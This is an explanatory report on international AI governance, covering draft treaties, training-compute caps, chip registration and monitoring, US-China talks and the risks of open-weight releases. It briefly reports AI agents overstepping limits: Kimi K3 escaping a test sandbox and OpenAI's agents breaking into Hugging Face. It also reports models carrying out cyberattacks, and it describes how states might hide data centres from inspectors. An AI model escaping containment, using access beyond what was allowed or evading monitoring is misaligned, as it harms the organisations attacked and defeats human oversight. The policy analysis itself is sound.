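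| What happens to violators | Sanctions, then sabotage or military attack | Sabotage or military attack | Left for governments to decide | Left for governments to decide |
| Published weights | Existing models stay in use, with a cap on further training | Restrict models that could help make weapons of mass destruction | The same thresholds for all advanced developers | Amodei opposes a general ban |

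### Inspectors and the use of force

Under the MIRI draft, a council initially made up of the United States and China would oversee a technical body, and either country could veto the body's decisions. Before a training run that needed approval, the developer would report its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would then have to approve the run in writing.

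The council could also order an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But both members would have to consent to the order, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other member could still use satellites and spies, and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

A country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, even in a country that had never joined. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters first.

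Both proposals depend on a threat to destroy data centres. Scher and colleagues propose announcing a numerical limit beforehand and having the council review each attack, while Hendrycks and colleagues would leave those judgements to each country. A written limit should make war by misunderstanding less likely, but it would also give members formal permission to attack countries that had never agreed to it.

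Open weights make either threat harder to use effectively. Bombing a data centre doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded, so a country that expected a rival to publish a dangerous model would have to attack before the upload, possibly during training, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

### Published weights under a training cap

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues concede that governments can't stop people from using those with public weights, so they propose limiting further training of any existing model to 10^23 FLOP. This limit matters because further training alone can make a model much more dangerous, as Z.ai found with GLM-5.3.

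The limit wouldn't stop people from removing safeguards. Somebody could train Kimi K3 on about 16 billion tokens without approval, and removing safeguards takes far less training than that.

The draft's hardware rules would affect very large models more. Clusters with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, or more memory than their combined 1,280 gigabytes, would have to be in monitored buildings. K3's published weights take up 1,561 gigabytes, so in ordinary use the model would have to run in one of those buildings. GLM-5.3 would take up only about 375 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so anyone could run it elsewhere. Inspectors in the monitored buildings would be looking for forbidden training and might not notice a customer using K3 to plan a cyberattack.

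None of the draft's 15 articles deals specifically with publishing weights. Developers could presumably publish a new model trained within the limits. But Scher and colleagues recommend that the United States and China start work now on standards for open-weight models that might help people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a technology should spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but should be restricted by governments if attackers could use it to cause a catastrophe. They would restrict AI that helps people make biological weapons or attack infrastructure, because a new virus can spread before anyone develops a treatment and power companies can take years to fix their software. They also want stronger protection for the weights of the most advanced models, though this would achieve little if the developer published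 them.

The effect of a red line would depend on how governments wrote it. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would restrict armed forces but not the release of model weights. If the red line were a model's ability to help design a biological weapon, an open-weight developer would have to ensure that nobody could restore that ability by fine-tuning.

### Why chips are the favoured control point

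Governments can control chips much more easily than weights, because K3 fits on a portable drive while the equipment to train a model like it fills a building. Very few companies can make the chips. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. TSMC and its competitors depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. China is developing its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well. Taiwan couldn't easily join a treaty as a state, but it already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

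Large data centres are also hard to hide. An H100 chip uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Satellites can photograph the power lines and substations, and infrared sensors can detect the waste heat. A government might disguise a data centre as an aluminium smelter, which uses a similar amount of electricity, so inspectors would visit smelters too.

Scher and colleagues believe intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the draft does not regulate clusters of that size. With 100,000 H100s, a developer could reach that total in less than three hours. An inspector who visited a large data centre once a month could therefore miss a violation, so the draft requires continuous monitoring.

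### Registering chips and monitoring their use

Under the draft treaty, each country would give the technical body a register of its large clusters, with the location, type and number of chips and their serial numbers where available. The country would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would check the register by comparing it with manufacturers' sales records, visiting sites and interviewing technicians.

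Scher and colleagues would have governments register the largest clusters first, with those of more than 10,000 H100s registered on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to register everything, but the appendix allows up to two years for the smallest clusters, which seems more realistic. Smuggled chips would be a particular problem, as Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

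A register shows where chips are but not what they are used for. Inspectors could monitor the building with tamper-proof cameras and measure its electricity use and network traffic. They could also ask the operator to declare each job, then rerun part of it themselves to check the result. Another method is to connect the chips with slow cables. With current methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so a company could still serve its customers but not train a new model.

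In time, chips could do some of the reporting themselves. To show its location, a chip would send a signed reply to a request from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip took 10 milliseconds, the chip could be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip could also keep a signed record of the jobs it ran, and *The Open Weight Paradox* suggests limiting how much computing a chip can do without such a record.

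The technology for reliable on-chip monitoring isn't ready. Some current chips have security features that could support location tracking through a software update, but their owners could refuse the update, and a capable government could probably defeat the tracking. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips able to withstand covert tampering by governments would take two to five years to develop. As of November 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate. They think adapting existing chips would take another year or two. Counting from November 2025, the most optimistic of these figures would put reliable on-chip monitoring in late 2028, so any earlier treaty would have to rely on people in data centres.

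### How long a pause by the leaders would last

If only the leading companies paused, their competitors would catch up. Suppose the developers of closed models are four months ahead, the gap NIST estimated for GLM-5.3. If they stop and everyone else continues at the same speed, the lead is gone in four months. More generally, if followers make r months' worth of progress each month, a lead of L months lasts L / r months. At half their former speed, the followers would need eight months to catch up, and at a quarter, 16.

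Followers who rely on distillation might well slow down, because the paused companies would offer no new models to learn from. But these followers could keep learning from existing models, so they might not slow down until they had almost caught up, too late to extend the pause by much. If they published their weights, anyone could soon download the strongest model in the world.

Four months would still be useful for fixing software vulnerabilities that the new models had found. It is much too short for the research that Scher and colleagues want finished before anyone builds superintelligence, since they would allow decades for that work. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, they think someone elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years, unless other countries joined the pause.

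### Why a fixed cap loses its effect

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, an equally capable one will take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years. After a little over four years, a developer could train it without exceeding the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP.

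| Efficiency gain per year | Computation needed after two years | Time until the model fits under the 10^24 cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.2 years |
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.6 years |
| 1.5 times | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 11.4 years |

*For a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today*

If training efficiency kept improving at the historical rate, the cap would have to fall by two-thirds every year to keep its effect. The permitted size of an unmonitored cluster would have to fall too. Sixteen H100s now take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but after two years of such gains they could train an equally capable model in 81 days. To make training take two years again, governments would have to monitor anyone with more than one H100. If the trend continued, home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train such a model.

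For that reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient training methods and chips, and training spread across many small sites. Members would have to forbid publishing banned research. A developer who released a fairly weak open-weight model could therefore break the rules if the accompanying paper explained a much better way to train it.

Research is harder to supervise than data centres, because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of it. Under the draft, officials would interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may by itself have reduced the necessary computation about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. The technical body's director could lower the cap immediately after a discovery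 like that, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to it.

Improvement may be slower than the historical rate under a cap, since researchers could not test their ideas on ever larger models. But even at half that rate, a fixed cap would need regular revision.

### Objections to a treaty

A treaty like this would give officials a great deal of power over research and computing. Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian governments could abuse it, but think the alternative is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, as few as one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. This argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon. Someone who doubts that would be accepting the definite harms of surveillance in return for protection that may never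 be needed.

The same disagreement affects how people weigh the lost benefits. Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models, and the technical body could permit larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. But general-purpose models might not improve for decades. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the loss. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, though a risk well below 10 percent could still justify precautions that require large sacrifices.

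One practical worry is that a country might secretly break the limits and overtake those that complied. With 10,000 hidden H100s, it would need about four months for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, during which foreign intelligence agencies might notice the electricity use or hear from staff. If efficiency tripled each year, the same run would take only about 13 days after two years, leaving less time to detect it. Nobody has yet tested this kind of monitoring against a government determined to evade it.

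Countries without strong models of their own complain instead that the treaty would stop them from training one, while American companies could keep selling the models they had already trained. Countries that refused to join couldn't buy AI chips from members. Scher and colleagues can reply that the cap would also bind the United States and China, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons. Members would also gain access to chips for permitted uses. Published weights would reduce the inequality further, because any country could still adapt K3, and K3 would go out of date much more slowly if nobody could train a successor.

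Gomes proposes letting model weights circulate and putting the controls in chips, overseen by an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. This would be fairer to countries that depend on open models, but he acknowledges that older chips lack these controls. The proposal would also do little about small models that run on ordinary computers. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold, so people can do more and more with hardware that no one would inspect.

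## What governments have agreed so far

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold official talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They had not announced any shared limit on training models or publishing weights. Larger groups of countries have set up a scientific panel, joint tests and a new organisation in Shanghai, but these mostly produce advice, voluntary promises or help for members.

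### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi agreed to start talks between their governments on AI when they met in Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement for the American side, and Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed it on 19 May, according to Malay Mail (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes Guo as calling for the two countries to work together on developing and governing AI. Guo announced only a dialogue, although some press reports mentioned "minimum guardrails".

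The US and China held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the next round as the first under Trump.

Xi visited Washington in September, and the White House published a fact sheet on the visit late on the 25th. The fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The dialogue therefore isn't limited to the smarter-than-human systems that MIRI's draft treaty would prevent.

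China calls the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), but only the name seems to differ. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that both governments announced the incident channel and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that Trump also called for cooperation, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, which describes no specific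 safety mechanism. Trump's position is consistent if he objects to rules written by many countries but accepts talks with one rival. That would leave room for an agreement with China, though in September he was also reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Bessent is the only source for the most specific result of the Shenzhen meeting. He told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first statement would cover a ship's automatic defence against an incoming missile, which may have to fire within seconds, but the second probably wouldn't.

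Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Xinhua's account of the meeting, carried by Global Times (2026), includes Xi's general call for human control but no military understanding. Bessent's claim is plausible, since Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But an American official's television interview is not enough to hold China to an agreement. Even a written agreement would restrict only how armed forces use AI and would not limit what companies publish.

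### Open weights in the American-Chinese talks

The fact sheet's AI announcements don't mention open weights, nor do Xinhua's account of Shenzhen and Bessent's descriptions of the dialogue, though officials may have discussed them in private. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) expected the agenda to include frontier model risks and intellectual property protection, and Chinese open-weight models are part of both disputes.

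Bessent seems to see Chinese models as a reason to compete. In the CNBC interview, he argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A lead can help defenders find vulnerabilities first, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who can download the models used in attacks.

In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he did say the dialogue would include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such testing matters a great deal for open-weight models. But American officials reportedly exempted these models from their own voluntary testing system in August, so they would be poorly placed to ask China to test its models before release.

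The incident channel could be useful sooner, although Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to report. If a gang in a third country fine-tuned Kimi K3 and used it to attack American hospitals, Washington could alert Beijing, and Moonshot's engineers might know how to recognise the model's work. Chinese police could help if any of the gang were in China, but nobody in Beijing could turn the model off.

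A warning about a closed model can lead directly to a shutdown. If a Chinese company discovered that an American developer's agents were breaking into its systems, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a call to Washington could reach the developer, the only company able to stop them. A warning about an open-weight model would be most valuable before publication, such as when Chinese testers find that a model due out the following week could help someone make a virus. Neither government has publicly promised to give warnings before publication.

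Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They are expected to discuss unresolved issues on tariff cuts and the tariff truce, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The report mentions no plan for a further agreement on AI.

### The United Nations

The UN has discussed AI for longer than Washington and Beijing have. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, interviewed in Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, traces the debate to a 2013 human rights report on autonomous weapons. Talks on these weapons began in Geneva in 2014, but the effort to produce a binding treaty recently suffered a setback.

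Dwan also helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a set of principles that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. She recalls that some developing countries objected to language on AI safety. They suspected that richer countries wanted to deny them a powerful technology, as they felt the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had done. She now sees more agreement on the need to manage risks.

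The compact, which isn't legally binding, is unusually direct about open models. It counts them among "digital public goods", along with open-source software and open data, provided that they do no harm and respect privacy and the law. It doesn't specify how to establish that a model does no harm, or who would decide, so governments can cite it in support of either publishing weights or testing them first.

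To continue this work, the General Assembly created a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts assess research on AI's benefits and risks. The dialogue is an annual meeting for governments and others, with its first sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The resolution lists open AI models among the dialogue's possible topics, but it limits both bodies to civilian AI. It also requires the panel's reports to be "non-prescriptive", so they can present evidence about open weights but can't recommend policies.

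The panel could still be useful if American and Chinese officials disagreed about how dangerous a model was, because its members come from many countries. But it would be difficult to persuade the United States to listen. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The panel only advises, but a government with that view is unlikely to let it decide which models its companies may release.

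Outside the UN system, countries have gone further in one respect by adopting a binding treaty, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. It binds the countries that ratify it, including any from outside Europe. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets countries exclude national security activities. It does not set a capability level above which developers must withhold a model.

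### AI and armed groups

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has paid more attention to open models than any other UN body. Its *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) announced a two-phase project. Researchers would first map how malicious actors could get access to AI, then look for policies to reduce the danger and judge whether existing arms control agreements could help.

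*Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), published by UNIDIR on 17 November 2026, examines the spread of open-source AI among malicious non-state actors and why policy has not kept pace with the technology. Non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, are harder to address through international agreements than governments are, because they don't sign treaties and have no embassies to receive complaints. Governments would therefore have to agree on what to do within their own borders.

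The Security Council imposed that kind of duty in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every country to have laws that stop non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials and technology. The resolution defines those materials and technology partly by reference to existing treaties, export control arrangements and national lists. To apply it to an AI model, a government would therefore first need to get the model's weights onto such a list, and most lists exempt published material. The Council could pass a new resolution about AI, but the United States or China could veto it.

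UN members have so far favoured practical help over new duties. At a General Assembly session on terrorists' misuse of AI, Saudi Arabia's ambassador called for more cooperation, shared expertise and investment in training. The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat* reports that Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of the internet, released tests of 27 models the same week. Open models with their safety training removed had the worst results. The group still opposed a ban and recommended acting where people evaluate and distribute models, which in practice would mean sites such as Hugging Face.

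UNIDIR opened a forum on AI and security in October. WAM's *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026) describes plans for voluntary guidelines for companies that make military AI tools, a shared vocabulary, and work on armed groups' use of AI. The shared vocabulary matters because governments use words such as "safety" and "autonomy" to mean different things. "Open source" also has more than one meaning, and an agreement that used the strict one would not cover Kimi K3.

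### Summit pledges

A separate series of AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The declaration from that meeting warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The United States and China both signed it, along with the EU and 26 other countries, but the declaration didn't require them to act on any particular model.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They agreed to define what level of risk from a model would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. The signatories include Meta, Mistral and NVIDIA, and two Chinese developers of open-weight models, Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) and MiniMax. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign.

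The commitments make no exception for open weights. Publishing a model's weights is presumably a way of deploying it, so a company that signed should withhold them if the model's risks exceed the company's limit. The companies also promised safeguards against the theft of "proprietary and unreleased" weights, which implies that they will release others.

Each company sets its own limit, however, and no outside body judges whether it has kept its promise. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 in August was in the spirit of the Seoul commitments, but whether Z.ai kept them depends on a limit it chose itself. A company could also comply by setting its limit so high that no model would reach it.

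Governments at the Seoul summit planned to work on shared risk thresholds in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the Paris declaration contained none. China signed it, while the United States and Britain refused. The summits also began to pay more attention to access and economic benefits, and India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. Open weights fit this agenda well, because a country without its own frontier developer may value access to a model more than a promise from the company that made it.

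### Safety institutes and shared evidence

The summits also led governments to set up testing bodies, which formed an international network in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network compares testing methods and runs joint exercises, but it cannot approve or forbid a model's release.

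American, British and Singaporean testers used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B for their first joint test. They found that small differences in method could change a model's score, which makes it seriously difficult for countries to apply a common threshold. If one country's testers score a model at 48 percent on a dangerous task and another's score it at 55, a limit of 50 percent would allow the model in the first country and forbid it in the second.

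China isn't a member, so the institutes test Chinese models without the involvement of the Chinese government, which could delay the release of the next one. China has a possible counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists among its sources. The association could exchange results with foreign institutes without a new treaty, and the dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on would be an obvious way to arrange this.

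The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives countries another common source of evidence. It came out on 3 February with the support of many governments, though it doesn't necessarily represent their views. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the report found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when a model's weights are open. The report also calls for better protection of critical infrastructure and for institutions that can respond to new threats, which a country can pursue on its own regardless of which models Moonshot or Meta releases next.

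### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a global body for AI cooperation in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of that body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and the UN secretary-general attended. Asia Times reported AI partnerships between China and 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at the conference in Shanghai that week. These nations may be the other founding members.

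Speeches that week focused on fairness. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that Xi called for a "just and equitable" system of AI governance. Xi also called for shared rules and technical standards. For many countries in the organisation, a fair system would give them access to good models, which China can offer.

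Homeland Security News Wire expects the organisation to spread Chinese open-weight models abroad, but warns that the same ability would also let it ration them. It also finds that Xi encouraged open source without conditions, while the planning ministry tied the sharing of models to compliance systems.

The organisation could withhold only what China keeps private, such as training methods, engineers' help and unpublished models. It could one day use these, along with the export help China has promised members, to reward countries that adopt common safety tests. But it would have little influence over American developers, and China, its most powerful member, has an interest in seeing its own models spread.

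### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments already coordinate export controls on dangerous technology through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia, India, Japan and most EU countries, but not China. They agree on lists of weapons and of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member writes the lists into its own law and decides whether to grant export licences. The arrangement isn't a treaty, and if one member refuses an export, the others don't have to.

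The lists cover software and technology as well as physical goods, so members could in principle add model weights. But the general notes to the lists exempt software and technology "in the public domain", meaning anyone may share them without restriction. Copyright alone doesn't remove the exemption. K3 probably qualifies for it even though Moonshot's licence requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement, because that condition restricts large-scale hosting more than it restricts sharing the file.

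Hacking tools show how the exemption works. In 2013 the members added to the control list software specially designed to create or control "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences. A general-purpose model that is good at hacking probably wasn't "specially designed" for it. A version fine-tuned only to break into computers might be, and a company that sold it privately to a foreign customer could need a licence. If the company posted the same weights online for anyone to download, they would fall under the exemption.

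The exemption exists because scientists couldn't easily publish or collaborate if they needed a licence to share a result with foreigners, and because controls achieve very little once everybody has the information. Neither reason applies well to the first publication of a dangerous model, when the weights are still private. Members could keep the exemption for public weights but require a licence for the first upload, as China's draft would. Any member could already do this alone, since the lists allow countries to have stricter controls.

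A joint change would need the consent of every member, including Russia. Relations with Russia have been so poor since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 that the United States and some allies have coordinated new controls outside the arrangement, such as those on quantum computers in 2024. They could control model weights the same way. Meta and Mistral would then need permission to publish a covered model, while Moonshot would be subject only to the rules of China, which has proposed to license most open releases automatically.

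## How much danger an open release adds

Requiring a licence for the first upload of a model's weights makes sense only if the upload would make serious harm more likely. Criminals and hostile governments already have search engines, accounts with closed services, and older open-weight models that nobody can withdraw. The danger a new release adds is the harm they could do with it that they couldn't do before.

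### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the expected harm over a given period if a developer publishes a model, minus the expected harm if it doesn't. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues brought the term into this debate with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which argued that existing research was insufficient to measure marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

Suppose 100 groups a year attempt a certain attack and 5 percent succeed with existing tools. If a new open-weight model raises the success rate to 8 percent, its marginal risk is three more successful attacks a year. But if the model also makes the attack easy enough to attract another 50 groups, 12 attacks succeed instead of five, so the marginal risk is seven. A laboratory test that measured only the success rate would miss four of those seven. The marginal risk can also be negative if defenders gain more from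 the model than attackers do.

The danger an open release adds also depends on other developers' plans. If a rival would publish an equally capable model four months later, the first release adds only four months of extra attacks. Every developer can make this argument about its competitors, though, and if they all act on it, a model this capable comes out as early as possible.

Kimi K3 shows how much the danger added by an open release depends on the comparison. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes several cyber tasks that the British and American testing bodies gave the model in July 2026. In one task, "The Last Ones", an attacker takes over a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers also used ExploitBench, the attack-writing test on which Z.ai reported GLM-5.3's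 scores. It covers 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript.

| Alternative to K3 | What the alternative can do | What K3 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Finds explanations, but a person has to carry out the attack | Carries out 17 of the 32 steps itself, on average |
| GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks in June | 11 steps on average; 24% on ExploitBench | Six more steps; 32% on ExploitBench |
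| The strongest American closed models, with safeguards off | 28.5 steps on average; full control of the target in about 20 of 41 cases | Nothing on these tests, since K3 gained full control in none of the 41 cases |
| The same closed models, with safeguards on | Less, but the testers didn't measure it | Depends on how often attackers get past the safeguards |

Comparing K3 with the American closed models understates the danger its release adds, because the testers had switched off those models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do. A comparison with web search would overstate the danger, because attackers already have other models.

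For a determined attacker, the fairest comparison is usually with the best older open-weight model, which they can already download and use without supervision. By that standard, K3 added a moderate amount of danger, but only until Z.ai published GLM-5.3 a month later, which scored 54.4 percent. Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.2 nearly matches the governments' figure, so its score for GLM-5.3 can probably be compared with K3's.

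K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't block the attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had a deliberate path for the attacker to find, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3 would probably do worse against a well-run bank's network.

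K3 escaped from a sandbox during a test by the American research company Frontier Security, but it didn't try to break into other companies' websites. Some news reports said that the test environment belonged to the British institute, but according to Insurance Journal (2026), Frontier Security ran the test independently, using sandbox software that the institute gives away. The escape is a reason to worry about how K3 behaves, but it doesn't show how much K3 would help a criminal.

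### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score on their Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They then found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that model.

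Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This test is generous to open models, and the average lag would have been six months if the researchers had required the open model's central estimate to be higher.

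Britain's AISI tested only cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from problems for a technically minded beginner to those for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

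| Tester | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber skills | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
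| Epoch AI | Cyber skills | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Testers disagree on whether open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on cyber skills than overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag for cyber skills than for general ability, although it measured the two at different times and with different models. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. A government that wanted to know how soon open models could help with biological weapons would need separate biology tests.

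The true lag may be longer than most of these figures. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving public scores. It adds that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half. But it also notes that private testers often use outside hosts, which may serve degraded versions of open models and make the gap look wider than it is. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

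The lag also doesn't show how much more dangerous the next open model will be. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber skill in April 2026, when it tested two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would match them between August and November, though AISI says it can't predict from its results whether this will happen. Such a release would add far more danger than one that matched an ordinary improvement, even if the lag were the same.

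### What defenders can do in the meantime

The lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models before attackers have something similar without safeguards. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got early access to Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla concludes in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

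A fix protects only the people who install it. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, partly because some users are slow to update. (Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains why it made an exception.) But Firefox's code is public, so an attacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong. This used to take scarce expertise, but Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes without human help.

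An open-weight model can now do the same kind of work. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 per release. The experiments differed too much to show that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview, but they do show that software companies have to deliver fixes faster after writing them, as well as find more bugs.

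A four-month lag can be very useful for a browser that updates itself, but a hospital with old equipment may not install a fix within a year. A few months also isn't long enough to develop and distribute a vaccine, so even an accurate estimate of the lag in biology might be of limited use. Only organisations with access to the strongest closed models get the full head start.

### Attacks with DeepSeek's model

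The results above all come from tests. The best-documented case of real attackers making large-scale use of a model from an open-weight developer is a campaign CrowdStrike described on 29 October 2026. A Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. It used ARTEX, a program that lets a language model plan and carry out a break-in, and ran it mainly on a DeepSeek model. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence firms, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

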